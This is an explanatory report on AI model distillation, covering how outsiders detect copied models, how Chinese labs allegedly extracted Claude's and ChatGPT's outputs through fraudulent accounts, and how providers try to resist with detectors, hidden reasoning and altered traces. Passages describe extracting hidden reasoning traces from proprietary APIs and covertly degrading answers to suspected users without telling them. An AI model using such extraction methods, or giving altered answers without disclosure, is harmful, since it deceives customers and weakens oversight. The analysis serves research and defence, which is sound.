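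American researchers also train on other companies' outputs. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT's, and Muennighoff and colleagues used Gemini's. Others have distilled DeepSeek's R1, whose licence expressly allows it. These research projects illustrate how common the technique is, but the researchers disclosed their sources, and the Gemini project used only 1,000 examples. The projects aren't evidence that a large Western company has secretly copied a competitor at anything like the scale Anthropic describes.

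The dispute is therefore mainly about permission and deception. OpenAI restricts using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission to do so. A startup in California can pay to use Claude to check its code or sort its data, but would break Anthropic's terms if it trained a rival model on the answers without permission. Alibaba can't buy access for either purpose, so even its routine programming requests had to come through accounts that hid its identity.

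## Can a model be shown to descend from another, and how much did copying contribute?

Outsiders can't check the providers' account records, but they can examine the models that the accused companies release. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, which lets researchers measure how likely a model is to write a given sentence. A model trained on Claude's or ChatGPT's outputs may repeat some of their wording, or even identify itself as Claude or ChatGPT.

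### Recognising a model by its wording

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new replies 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal came from word choice. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A classifier trained on replies with their words shuffled still scored 88.9%, and one trained on Chinese translations scored 91.8%.

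Student models inherit these habits. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% from guessing.

To look for resemblances, they also left one model out of the classifier's training data and then had the classifier label that model's replies. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. That doesn't show that Grok copied ChatGPT, because the classifier had to pick one of the models it was trained on. The test also can't show the direction of copying. The classifier attributed 55.9% of GPT-4o's replies to Microsoft's Phi-4, but if either model learned from the other, it was Phi-4, which came out months after GPT-4o and was trained on a large amount of AI-written text.

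### Models that give the wrong name

Chatbots sometimes claim to be a competitor's product. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeatedly rewriting 50 starting prompts to get past each model's trained identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 7% when the researchers counted only prompts that didn't mention an identity.

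Results for base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, suggest that a model giving a false identity is weak evidence of descent. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 28.8% of attempts, more often than DeepSeek-V3, while the chatbot version did so in 8.2%. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate fell from 21.1% in the base version to zero in the chatbot version. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled, but it is more likely that base models were trained on chatbot transcripts from the web and have not yet been trained to give their own names. The zero for Qwen also suggests that a company can easily train the mistake away, whatever data its model learned from.

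A second test scored how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Llama 3.63, while an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. To check the measure, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the test data, and its similarity score rose with each round of training. But the model may have memorised the answers, since it was tested on the same questions.

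### Comparing a model with its predecessor

All models predict some text well because the text is predictable, so a good fit to Claude's writing means little by itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by comparing the suspected student with an older model from the same family:

score = older model's loss − suspected student's loss

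Both losses are measured on the same text, written by a possible teacher. Suppose the older model has a loss of 1.0 on Claude's text and the newer one has a loss of 0.8. Claude's score is the difference, 0.2. If every other possible teacher scores about 0.05, some change between the two versions made the newer model better at predicting Claude's text in particular.

Rawat and colleagues tested this method on 19 student models they had trained themselves, and it picked the right teacher from four candidates almost every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1. But given only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, it was wrong for all seven. This is a serious limitation for Claude and GPT, whose reasoning is hidden.

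Deciding whether any of the candidates was the model's teacher is harder. Under this method, the answer is yes only if the best candidate beats the second-best by a large enough margin, which the researchers have to set using known cases.

| Models tested | Correct decisions | Wrong teacher named when the true one was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New students of familiar teachers | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
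| Students of an unfamiliar teacher | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |
| Public students of R1 | 26 of 28 | 0 of 7 |

An accusation involving a new frontier model is most like the second row, where the method was right 61% of the time. Even the first row's result, zero false positives in 19 cases, is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 15%. These tests also provide little evidence about models that never had an AI teacher, because every negative case was a distilled student whose real teacher the researchers had left off the list.

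In a separate test for distillation from o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that use unusual characters more often than other models do, the researchers did include models not known to be distilled. Four models distilled from o1 scored between 0.057 and 0.073, and nine comparison models scored between −0.073 and 0.037. R1 scored 0.94, which suggests some influence from o1. However, the researchers had to compare R1 with a much older DeepSeek model, so the score reflects everything that changed between the two. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying.

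### Shared ancestors and AI text on the web

The same method ranked R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. Rawat and colleagues don't trust this result, partly because the only older OpenAI model they could use for comparison was GPT-2 XL. They suggest that all three models may have learned from o1. Because o1's reasoning is hidden, the method underrates it as a teacher, and other models that learned from it can look like the source instead.

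Influence can also pass through several models. QwQ-32B strongly resembled R1, and its preview version didn't explain the resemblance. R1 came out between the two QwQ releases. If R1 was trained on o1's outputs, QwQ-32B could have picked up some of o1's traits without Alibaba querying o1.

Companies also collect AI-written text from the web, sometimes unintentionally. In a later version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. Developers publish whole sessions with Claude and other agents. A resemblance to Claude may therefore show that a model learned from Claude's text, but it does not show that the model's developer opened fake accounts to get that text.

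A watermark could provide clearer evidence. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the provider's model slightly favours one of them. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If a student model used it 51% of the time over 100,000 tokens, its output would contain 1,000 more favoured tokens than expected, while chance would typically account for a difference of about 160. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can weaken or remove such signals. The provider also has to add the watermark before the copying starts. In addition, people may post watermarked answers online, where any company could collect them.

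### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In an appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs that two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had learned from American ones. They took a short opening from reasoning they had already decoded from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, placed it at the start of another model's reasoning, and let that model continue.

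The first test used 30 difficult questions, half of them on science and mathematics. The openings were the first 1% of each trace, often fewer than ten tokens. The researchers measured how much wording the model's final answer shared with the answer from the model that supplied the opening. They used the closest match from each batch of up to 100 attempts. As a control, they used Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines.

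| Model tested | Source of the opening | Science overlap without and with the opening | Other subjects, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160, 0.305 | 0.203, 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205, 0.217 | 0.239, 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337, 0.359 | 0.263, 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411, 0.414 | 0.306, 0.320 |

Only the increases in the first row were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Without the opening, Kimi K3's answers were less similar to Opus's than Inkling's were. A few words of Claude's reasoning seem to trigger a style that Kimi K3 doesn't normally use. Training on similar openings followed by Claude's answers might produce this effect, but other explanations are possible.

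The second test was for memorised text. On the same questions, Kimi K3 would have needed about ten billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage of Opus's reasoning, so there was no sign that it had memorised the traces. When given all of Opus's reasoning, Kimi K3 would have needed about 100,000 attempts to reproduce a passage from Opus's final answer, and GLM-5.2 about ten million. Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have needed more than 100 trillion.

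A third test compared the models' reasoning styles on 90 maths and programming problems. When given a four-word opening from Opus, GLM-5.2 shared 15 of its 40 most characteristic phrases with Opus, and Kimi K3 shared 12. Without it, neither shared any with Opus, though Kimi K3 shared 12 with Sol. But many of the shared phrases were variations on a few mannerisms, such as "hmm let me reconsider", and a classifier could still easily tell the Chinese models' reasoning from the American models'.

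The control openings show that some of the effect occurs even when the opening doesn't come from Opus. Openings taken from a model's own earlier reasoning changed little, but an opening from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, also made Kimi K3 slightly more like Opus. It shortened Kimi K3's typical reasoning from 5,700 tokens to 3,500. An opening from Opus shortened it to 2,500.

Panfilov and colleagues say their analysis can't establish distillation. They had no positive control, such as a model they had trained on Opus's reasoning, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be in a model that was actually distilled from Opus. They also didn't use openings from Fable 5, the model that US agencies say Moonshot copied. Their results for Kimi K3 fit Anthropic's separate claim that Moonshot sent many requests to Opus, but they don't show how much Opus's answers improved Kimi K3.

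### Competing accounts of the contribution

In September 2026, US agencies called distillation the core of the accused companies' model development. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies said Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both are part of post-training, which happens after a model has learned from a much larger body of general text.

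The White House had been more cautious in April. According to ASIS International, it said in a memo that distilled models don't match the originals but can "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, describes distillation in general as transferring abilities with "minimal performance loss". The agencies and the White House could both be right, since a company can rely heavily on distillation and still produce an incomplete copy.

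Other official findings address whether copying happened but not how much it helped. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, quotes the committee's 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that engineering alone doesn't explain the efficiency of Chinese models, but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much distillation contributed.

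SCSP's October 2026 report tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges that Chinese engineering has made real gains.

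The timing also makes the chart hard to use as evidence of copying. Most of the narrowing happened before 2025, whereas the campaigns dated in Anthropic's September report took place in 2026. Earlier copying from OpenAI may have helped R1, but the chart doesn't distinguish its effect from that of DeepSeek's own work.

DeepSeek's research offers better evidence of the companies' own contribution. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to over 70%. The starting model, V3, had learned from web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero wasn't completely free of outside influence. Still, most of the gain came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

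The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that calls distillation a national security threat, says China also has the talent, energy and data to rival American developers, but much less computing power. A critique published by Fudan University attributes the American response to unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

### How much text did the campaigns yield?

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax. It didn't say how long they were, so any estimate in tokens has to assume a length. In Rawat and colleagues' tests on maths and reasoning questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged as few as 230 words per answer and Claude Opus 4.5 as many as 2,777. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 300 to 3,700 tokens per answer.

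| Company | Exchanges | Total at 300 tokens each | Total at 3,700 tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 45 million | 555 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 3.9 billion | 48 billion |

For comparison, DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train its student models and for R1's later fine-tuning. About 600,000 of them involved reasoning. If these were as long as R1's responses in Rawat and colleagues' tests, the dataset contained roughly 3 to 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would then equal 1% to 19% of the dataset's size, and MiniMax's would be 1 to 16 times its size.

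MiniMax therefore had enough text for a large post-training dataset, if most of its exchanges were usable. That is a big assumption, because a coding agent's exchange may consist of one short command. Even 48 billion tokens would be only about 0.3% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so Claude's answers could not have replaced pretraining.

Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February total. Even a small amount of data can have a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's AIME score with 1,000 well-chosen examples. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and a one-word grade can be useful in training even though it adds almost nothing to the token count.

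### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's training cost became part of this argument because it seemed too low for such a capable model. Just Security puts R1's reported cost at roughly $6 million, but the widely quoted $5.6 million is for V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek calculated that figure in its V3 technical report by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It later reported spending another $294,000 on training R1.

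| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |

The total leaves out earlier research, salaries and the cost of obtaining data, including the distilled data that the US agencies complain about. But initial training accounts for about 96% of the total, and using another model's answers in post-training would not have made initial training cheaper. Copying could help explain why the finished model was so good for the money, but not why the chips cost so little to run.

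Buying the answers would not have added much either. At $15 per million output tokens, a typical price for Claude Sonnet, the 150,000 exchanges would have cost less than $10,000, not counting the prompts. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "value" means what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally useful data itself. That could be far more than $10,000, but the agencies gave no figure.

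### An experiment that could separate the contributions

A company could measure the effect directly by training the same model twice, once with the disputed data and once without. Both versions would need the same amount of computing and the same later reinforcement learning. The company would also have to repeat the training several times and use new test questions, since chance or leaked answers could otherwise explain a small difference.

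Even then, the share might depend on how one calculates it. Suppose an experiment produced these scores:

| | Without the company's new methods | With the company's new methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without copied data | 40 | 60 |
| With copied data | 55 | 70 |

The total gain is 30 points. Copied data adds 15 points, half the total, when used with the old methods, but only 10 points, a third of the total, when used with the new ones. Both shares are correct, so anyone who claims that copying accounted for a certain share of a model's progress needs to state what they compared.

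A third version should replace the copied data with an equal amount from a model that the company may legally use, such as R1. If that version scored 68, the company would have gained only 2 points by using the copied data instead of the legal alternative. This comparison is the most relevant one for judging how much the company gained by breaking the rules, while removing the data altogether shows how much it depended on having a teacher model.

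Only the accused companies can run these tests on their actual training data and methods. Anthropic could run a partial version if it has kept the exchanges it attributes to them. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published base versions of some of their models, so Anthropic could train one copy of a base model on the logged answers and another copy on R1's answers. Comparing the two would show how useful Claude's answers could have been to that model, but not what either company did with them.

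## How can providers resist distillation, and at what cost?

American providers want to stop supplying their models' answers to rivals, however much those answers have helped the rivals so far. They can act when a customer opens an account, as queries arrive, or before they send an answer. The first two approaches depend on telling distillers from honest customers. Providers can withhold or change outputs for everyone, but then honest customers also get less useful answers.

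### Identity checks and usage limits

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Some honest students and small companies will presumably face delays or refusals as a result. The resale networks that serve Chinese labs already use false identities and stolen payment cards. Stricter checks make each account more expensive for them but may not keep them out.

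Usage limits force a distiller to obtain more accounts. But the roughly 24,000 distilling accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged only about 700 exchanges each. A programmer with a busy coding agent might send that many in a week. A cap low enough to hinder the average distilling account would also interrupt ordinary customers.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for unusual usage by comparing what subscribers use with what they pay, and by watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or send as much traffic as a large business. These checks could expose a subscription shared by a team of developers, and could also flag a new subscriber trying to finish a project within a week.

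### Why single queries reveal so little

In February, Anthropic published a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". An ordinary user could write the same prompt. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

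It has therefore built classifiers to detect distillation patterns, including attempts to elicit reasoning, and tools to detect coordination between accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every distillation method it describes also has benign uses. For example, a student might ask for a step-by-step solution, and a developer might ask a model to explain the grade it gave an answer.

Even an accurate detector can flag many honest users, because they far outnumber distillers. Suppose a provider has 5 million honest accounts and 24,000 distilling ones, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers.

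| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number of honest accounts flagged | Distilling accounts caught | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50,000 | 21,600 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 21,600 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 21,600 | 2% |

Even a detector that correctly clears 99% of honest accounts would flag mostly innocent ones. The innocent share could be higher still in practice, because the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report belonged to three campaigns and may not all have been active at once.

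Collecting more evidence about each account should help. Suppose a certain kind of prompt is three times as likely to come from a distilling account as from an honest one. Seeing one such prompt raises the chance that the account is distilling from about 0.5% to 1.4%. Five raise it to 54%, and ten to more than 99%.

But this calculation is valid only if each prompt is independent evidence, and an honest company may run the same instruction on 10,000 contracts. After the first request, the provider learns very little from the other 9,999 about whether the company is distilling. Links between accounts are more informative, particularly shared payment methods and synchronised requests. These can also have innocent explanations, since a university laboratory may pay for all its members with one card and start all its experiments at midnight.

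The mistakes would also fall mainly on customers whose legitimate use resembles distillation. Researchers who compare models, for example, look much more like distillers than someone who asks for an occasional recipe, because they send thousands of similar questions and often want to see the reasoning.

### Sharing evidence between companies

If a distiller splits its traffic among three providers, each sees only part of it. Anthropic shares technical details of the campaigns it finds, and the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare what they see. According to ASIS International, the White House already had plans in April to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate.

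SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing labs have no established mechanism for doing this on the scale the agencies want. The advisory doesn't specify who would run such a mechanism or what legal protection the participants would have.

Sharing could also spread errors. If one provider wrongly flags a small developer and passes on the developer's payment details or network address, the developer might lose access to several providers' models. An appeal to the first provider wouldn't necessarily correct the others' records.

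### Withholding the reasoning

Most large providers of closed models already return a summary instead of the full reasoning, and they have fixed the encrypted blocks that let outsiders recover it. This protects the exact text but does less to protect the model's abilities, because summaries and answers still contain information useful for distillation.

Javaheri and colleagues reconstructed approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. This reasoning could improve a student about as much as full traces once the student had also gone through reinforcement learning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that students learned something from commercial models' summaries even without reinforcement learning. In the Trace Inversion experiments, by contrast, training directly on answers and summaries made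 a student much worse. The effect of a summary evidently depends on the student and how its developer uses the text.

A provider could release even less, but the product would soon become less useful. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher may need every step for their work, and a distiller wants the same steps as training data, so removing some of them would make the proof less useful to both.

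### Steering the choice of tokens

Anti-distillation methods instead change the text so that people can still use it but a student model learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is generating its output. Their method adjusts the score of each possible next token:

score(k) = ln p(k)/τ + λΔ(k)

Here p(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, and τ is the temperature. Δ(k) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ controls how strongly that estimate affects the choice. The server then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

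The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small proxy model. To calculate the harm exactly, it would have to train the proxy on every possible next token and retest it each time. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut:

Δ(k) = [ln q′(k) − ln q(k)] / ε

where q(k) is the proxy's probability for the token. The provider also keeps a second copy of the proxy, whose weights it has shifted slightly in the direction that most increases its errors on a chosen task. That copy gives the token the probability q′(k), and ε sets the size of the shift. If the worsened copy favours a token more than the original does, training on that token should push a student towards the worsened copy. The server needs only two runs of the proxy for each token it generates.

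In the earlier sentence about the failing login test, the teacher gives "expired" a probability of 0.7, "changed" 0.2 and "leaked" 0.1. If τ is 1 and λΔ is −0.5 for "expired", +0.5 for "changed" and 0 for "leaked", the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.12. The teacher still writes "expired" about half the time, but it writes "changed" almost twice as often as before.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters. The teacher could still score 70% when training on its traces left the student worse than it had been before distillation. When they degraded the traces only by raising the sampling temperature, the teacher's score had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on the student.

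Seventy percent is still a large drop in accuracy if it refers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which later studies measured about 89% for the same teacher. The text also gets worse. In one sample from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, the reasoning repeats the word "fiber" and includes a statement that the model's main role is to provide a kind of software request, but the model then solves the problem correctly.

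### Training the teacher to be hard to copy

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the model itself. They retrain only its final layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into token probabilities. In effect, the training minimises

loss = L − λD

where L is the ordinary loss on correct answers, and D measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from those of one or more proxy students. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of a student's cross-entropy loss that it could eliminate by matching the teacher perfectly. In the three-token example it is 0.89 − 0.80, or about 0.09. The second term applies only to the reasoning, so that the training doesn't deliberately distort the final answer.

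This adds nothing to the cost of generating text, but the provider has to choose λ carefully. One value left the teacher almost unchanged and gave modest protection. The paper's main results used triple that value, and roughly tripling it again reduced the performance of both teacher and student to near zero.

In those main results, the teachers' scores changed by +2.1 to −2.4 points, while the students' scores fell by 8 to 39 points. Li and colleagues describe the students' baseline once as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and once as the original student with no distillation. A large drop from the distilled student's score might only cancel what distillation had added, whereas a drop from the original student's score would mean that training on the defended text left the student worse than before.

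Customers may notice the change in the reasoning even when the answers are right. In a typical successful case, the reasoning expressed more doubt and included more redundant checks. In a rarer failure, it mixed languages and became meaningless.

### Rewriting the trace afterwards

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher finish and then have a second model rewrite its reasoning. They look for a rewriting method R that satisfies two conditions:

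A(student trained on original traces) − A(student trained on rewritten traces) > δ

A(original teacher) − A(teacher after rewriting) ≤ ε

A is accuracy, δ is a large margin and ε is a small one. In the best version, a language model proposes rewriting instructions, and the researchers score each one by how much it harms a group of proxy students.

This rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving them below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The teacher, which had 7 billion weights, improved by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion and corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no much stronger model to rewrite its responses, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every one.

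Ma and colleagues tried twice to make better use of the rewritten traces, but the harm remained. They also say their method preserves the meaning of the reasoning, but Allouah and colleagues found that the method can significantly reduce the quality of the traces.

### Making the changes harder to notice

A distiller that notices strange traces can decide not to train on them, and the US agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore include detectability in the objective:

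max over D in B, min over M in F, of E[loss of M(D)]

The provider chooses a set of traces D from the permitted set B, which contains only traces close enough to normal ones. The distiller then chooses, from the available methods F, the training method M that gives its student the lowest expected loss. The provider chooses D to make that lowest loss as high as possible.

The practical method, TARS, is much simpler than solving this problem. It removes "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. The provider finds them by measuring how much attention the model pays to each sentence when processing later ones. TARS removes expressions of uncertainty first, then statements of plans, and finally self-checks. It doesn't alter the problem or final answer, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

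Student models learned less as TARS removed more sentences, but it is less clear whether the changes are hard to notice. A judge model rated the original GSM8K traces 4.89 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.68 when TARS removed up to five sentences per trace, 3.12 with up to ten removed and 1.06 with up to thirty. The text also became up to 6.8 times as hard for another language model to predict, while antidistillation sampling made it slightly easier to predict than normal.

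Hartman and colleagues' comparison with antidistillation sampling also needs care. In their tests, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's GSM8K score from 88.9% to between 38.6% and 11.4%, but all these settings were harsher than those at which Savani and colleagues' teacher kept 70% or more. On MATH, the weakest setting lowered the teacher's score by less than one point.

| Method | Teacher | Students | Effect on teacher's accuracy | Effect on students |
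| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antidistillation sampling | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Falls to 70% | Score below the undistilled student |
| DOGe | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | +2.1 to −2.4 points | Lose 8 to 39 points |
| Trace rewriting | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rises by about 3% and 22% | Lose up to 61.3% |
| TARS | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 1.7B | None | Learn less as more sentences go |

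### What makes an output useful to a student?

Allouah and colleagues offer a general way to think about these methods. If v is the value of an output for training a student, the provider's best response is to release outputs with probability proportional to

p × e^(−λv)

where p is the output's normal probability. This makes valuable training examples rarer while keeping the model close to its usual behaviour. Antidistillation sampling is a special case with one particular estimate of v.

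They propose an estimate that needs less computation, which is the gap between the probabilities that the teacher and a small proxy assign to the same text. This amounts to blending the two models' probabilities. In the three-token example, an equal blend gives "expired" a probability of about 0.60, between the teacher's 0.7 and the student's 0.5. The output becomes more like what the student would have written anyway, so the student learns less from it. On GSM8K, the overhead was about 1.6 times the teacher's generation time, compared with 2.9 times for the best existing defence.

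DOGe does the reverse and pushes the teacher away from the proxy. Oddly, both approaches work, which suggests that researchers don't yet agree on what makes text good training material.

Most tests also assume that the distiller trains on every output equally. When Allouah and colleagues dropped that assumption, students of the best-defended teachers scored roughly 50% higher than in the standard test. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which presents a defence that changes the style of the traces, also criticises earlier studies for assuming a naive distiller. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher can keep its accuracy while its reasoning becomes unnatural or useless to customers, so researchers also need to measure fluency and usability.

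### From small students to large laboratories

The students in these experiments had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. A large laboratory's student would probably be much bigger and already good at maths and code. The laboratory might need the teacher only for the hardest problems, and could compare the teacher's outputs with plenty of other training data. A proxy with 3 billion parameters may therefore predict the behaviour of another small model well but that of a much larger student poorly.

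Savani and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, whereas a large laboratory could train all the model's weights. It would also normally follow distillation with reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues tested that last difference. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. The defence had harmed the student right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one trained without a teacher. The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher also performed very badly. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

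Their student model had only half a billion weights, so this experiment doesn't measure what a large laboratory would lose either. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten traces hurt their more capable students more, which could mean that the defence works better against larger models. But they tested only small models and didn't follow distillation with reinforcement learning. No experiment has shown that altered outputs would seriously slow a well-funded competitor.

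### Worse answers for suspects

If a defence has too many drawbacks to apply to everyone, a provider can reserve it for suspicious accounts. The US agencies recommend this, and SecureWorld lists the changes they suggest: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. Changing the line of reasoning or the style need not make an answer worse, but shallower reasoning probably would on hard problems, where customers most need help.

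The agencies advise providers not to tell suspected distillers that their answers have been altered, since distillers could then look for a way around the change. This is sensible for actual distillers, but honest customers flagged by mistake would not be told either. In the example with 5 million honest accounts, a 1% false-alarm rate would give 50,000 honest customers altered answers, though a blanket defence would affect far more. A developer paying full price might spend days trying to work out why the coding agent had become worse at fixing bugs.

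SecureWorld notes that any heavy user may now reasonably wonder whether this is happening to them. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes. But the provider first has to recognise these users, and a graduate student running a large test from an ordinary account looks a lot like a distiller. If the provider mistakes the student for one, the student could publish results for a weaker version of the model than other customers receive.

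Anthropic says it is developing product, API and model-level safeguards that reduce the value of outputs for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It hasn't published measurements that would let outsiders check whether this is possible.

If providers treat distillation itself as suspicious, they will also harm people who use it legitimately. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* supports stopping people who break into or jailbreak APIs, but objects to the term "distillation attack" because it could make all distillation look suspect. Universities and small companies rely on the technique to make useful models they can afford to run. Many of them could switch to open models as teachers, but they would lose access to whatever the best closed models do better.

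### The case for showing the reasoning

Customers have good reasons to want the full trace. If an agent changes the wrong part of a login system, the trace may show which mistaken assumption caused the error. Hartman and colleagues argue that traces help people trust answers by showing how the model reached them, while summaries can invent details or hide important steps. Outside researchers need the full traces even more, since some official summaries appear to have misrepresented the reasoning.

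Providers answer that the same text helps competitors, and OpenAI also prefers not to show users unpolished reasoning. Anthropic adds that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that anyone can use the copy if its developer publishes the weights. On this view, a summary is a compromise that gives customers some insight but withholds the most useful training data.

The competitive argument for hiding traces is reasonable, but hiding them hurts customers more than it hurts large rival laboratories. A large laboratory can reconstruct some of what it needs and make up for the rest with reinforcement learning, while a customer who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs the real trace.

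Savani and colleagues present anti-distillation partly as a response to the pressure on providers to hide or summarise reasoning. If altered traces were safe to publish, customers might be able to read more of them. With antidistillation sampling or DOGe, customers would see the text the model worked from, but working from altered text can make its answer worse. Trace rewriting and TARS avoid this risk by editing the reasoning afterwards, so the customer no longer reads a full record of how the model reached its answer. TARS is a particular problem for anyone inspecting a model, because it first removes the sentences in which the model expresses doubt.

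Providers could instead give the original traces to selected outsiders, much as Claude 4 customers could once ask Anthropic for the full reasoning. A similar arrangement for researchers would expose far less text than publishing every trace, and providers wouldn't have to alter the traces. But the provider would choose who could examine its models, and a well-known institute would qualify more easily than an unknown critic.

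## What do contracts, law and government policy protect?

A provider whose technical defences fail can sue the distiller or ask the government to act, but it isn't clear that the distiller has broken any law. When Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs had "illicitly" extracted Claude's abilities, *License to Distill*, an analysis from the investment firm Variant, interpreted this as a claim that distilling a competitor's model is illegal. Gizmodo interpreted Anthropic's accusations more narrowly, as complaints about broken terms of service. No court appears to have decided whether an AI company can stop a competitor from distilling its model, so lawyers have to argue from cases about scraped websites, copied databases and departing employees.

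### Breaking the terms of service

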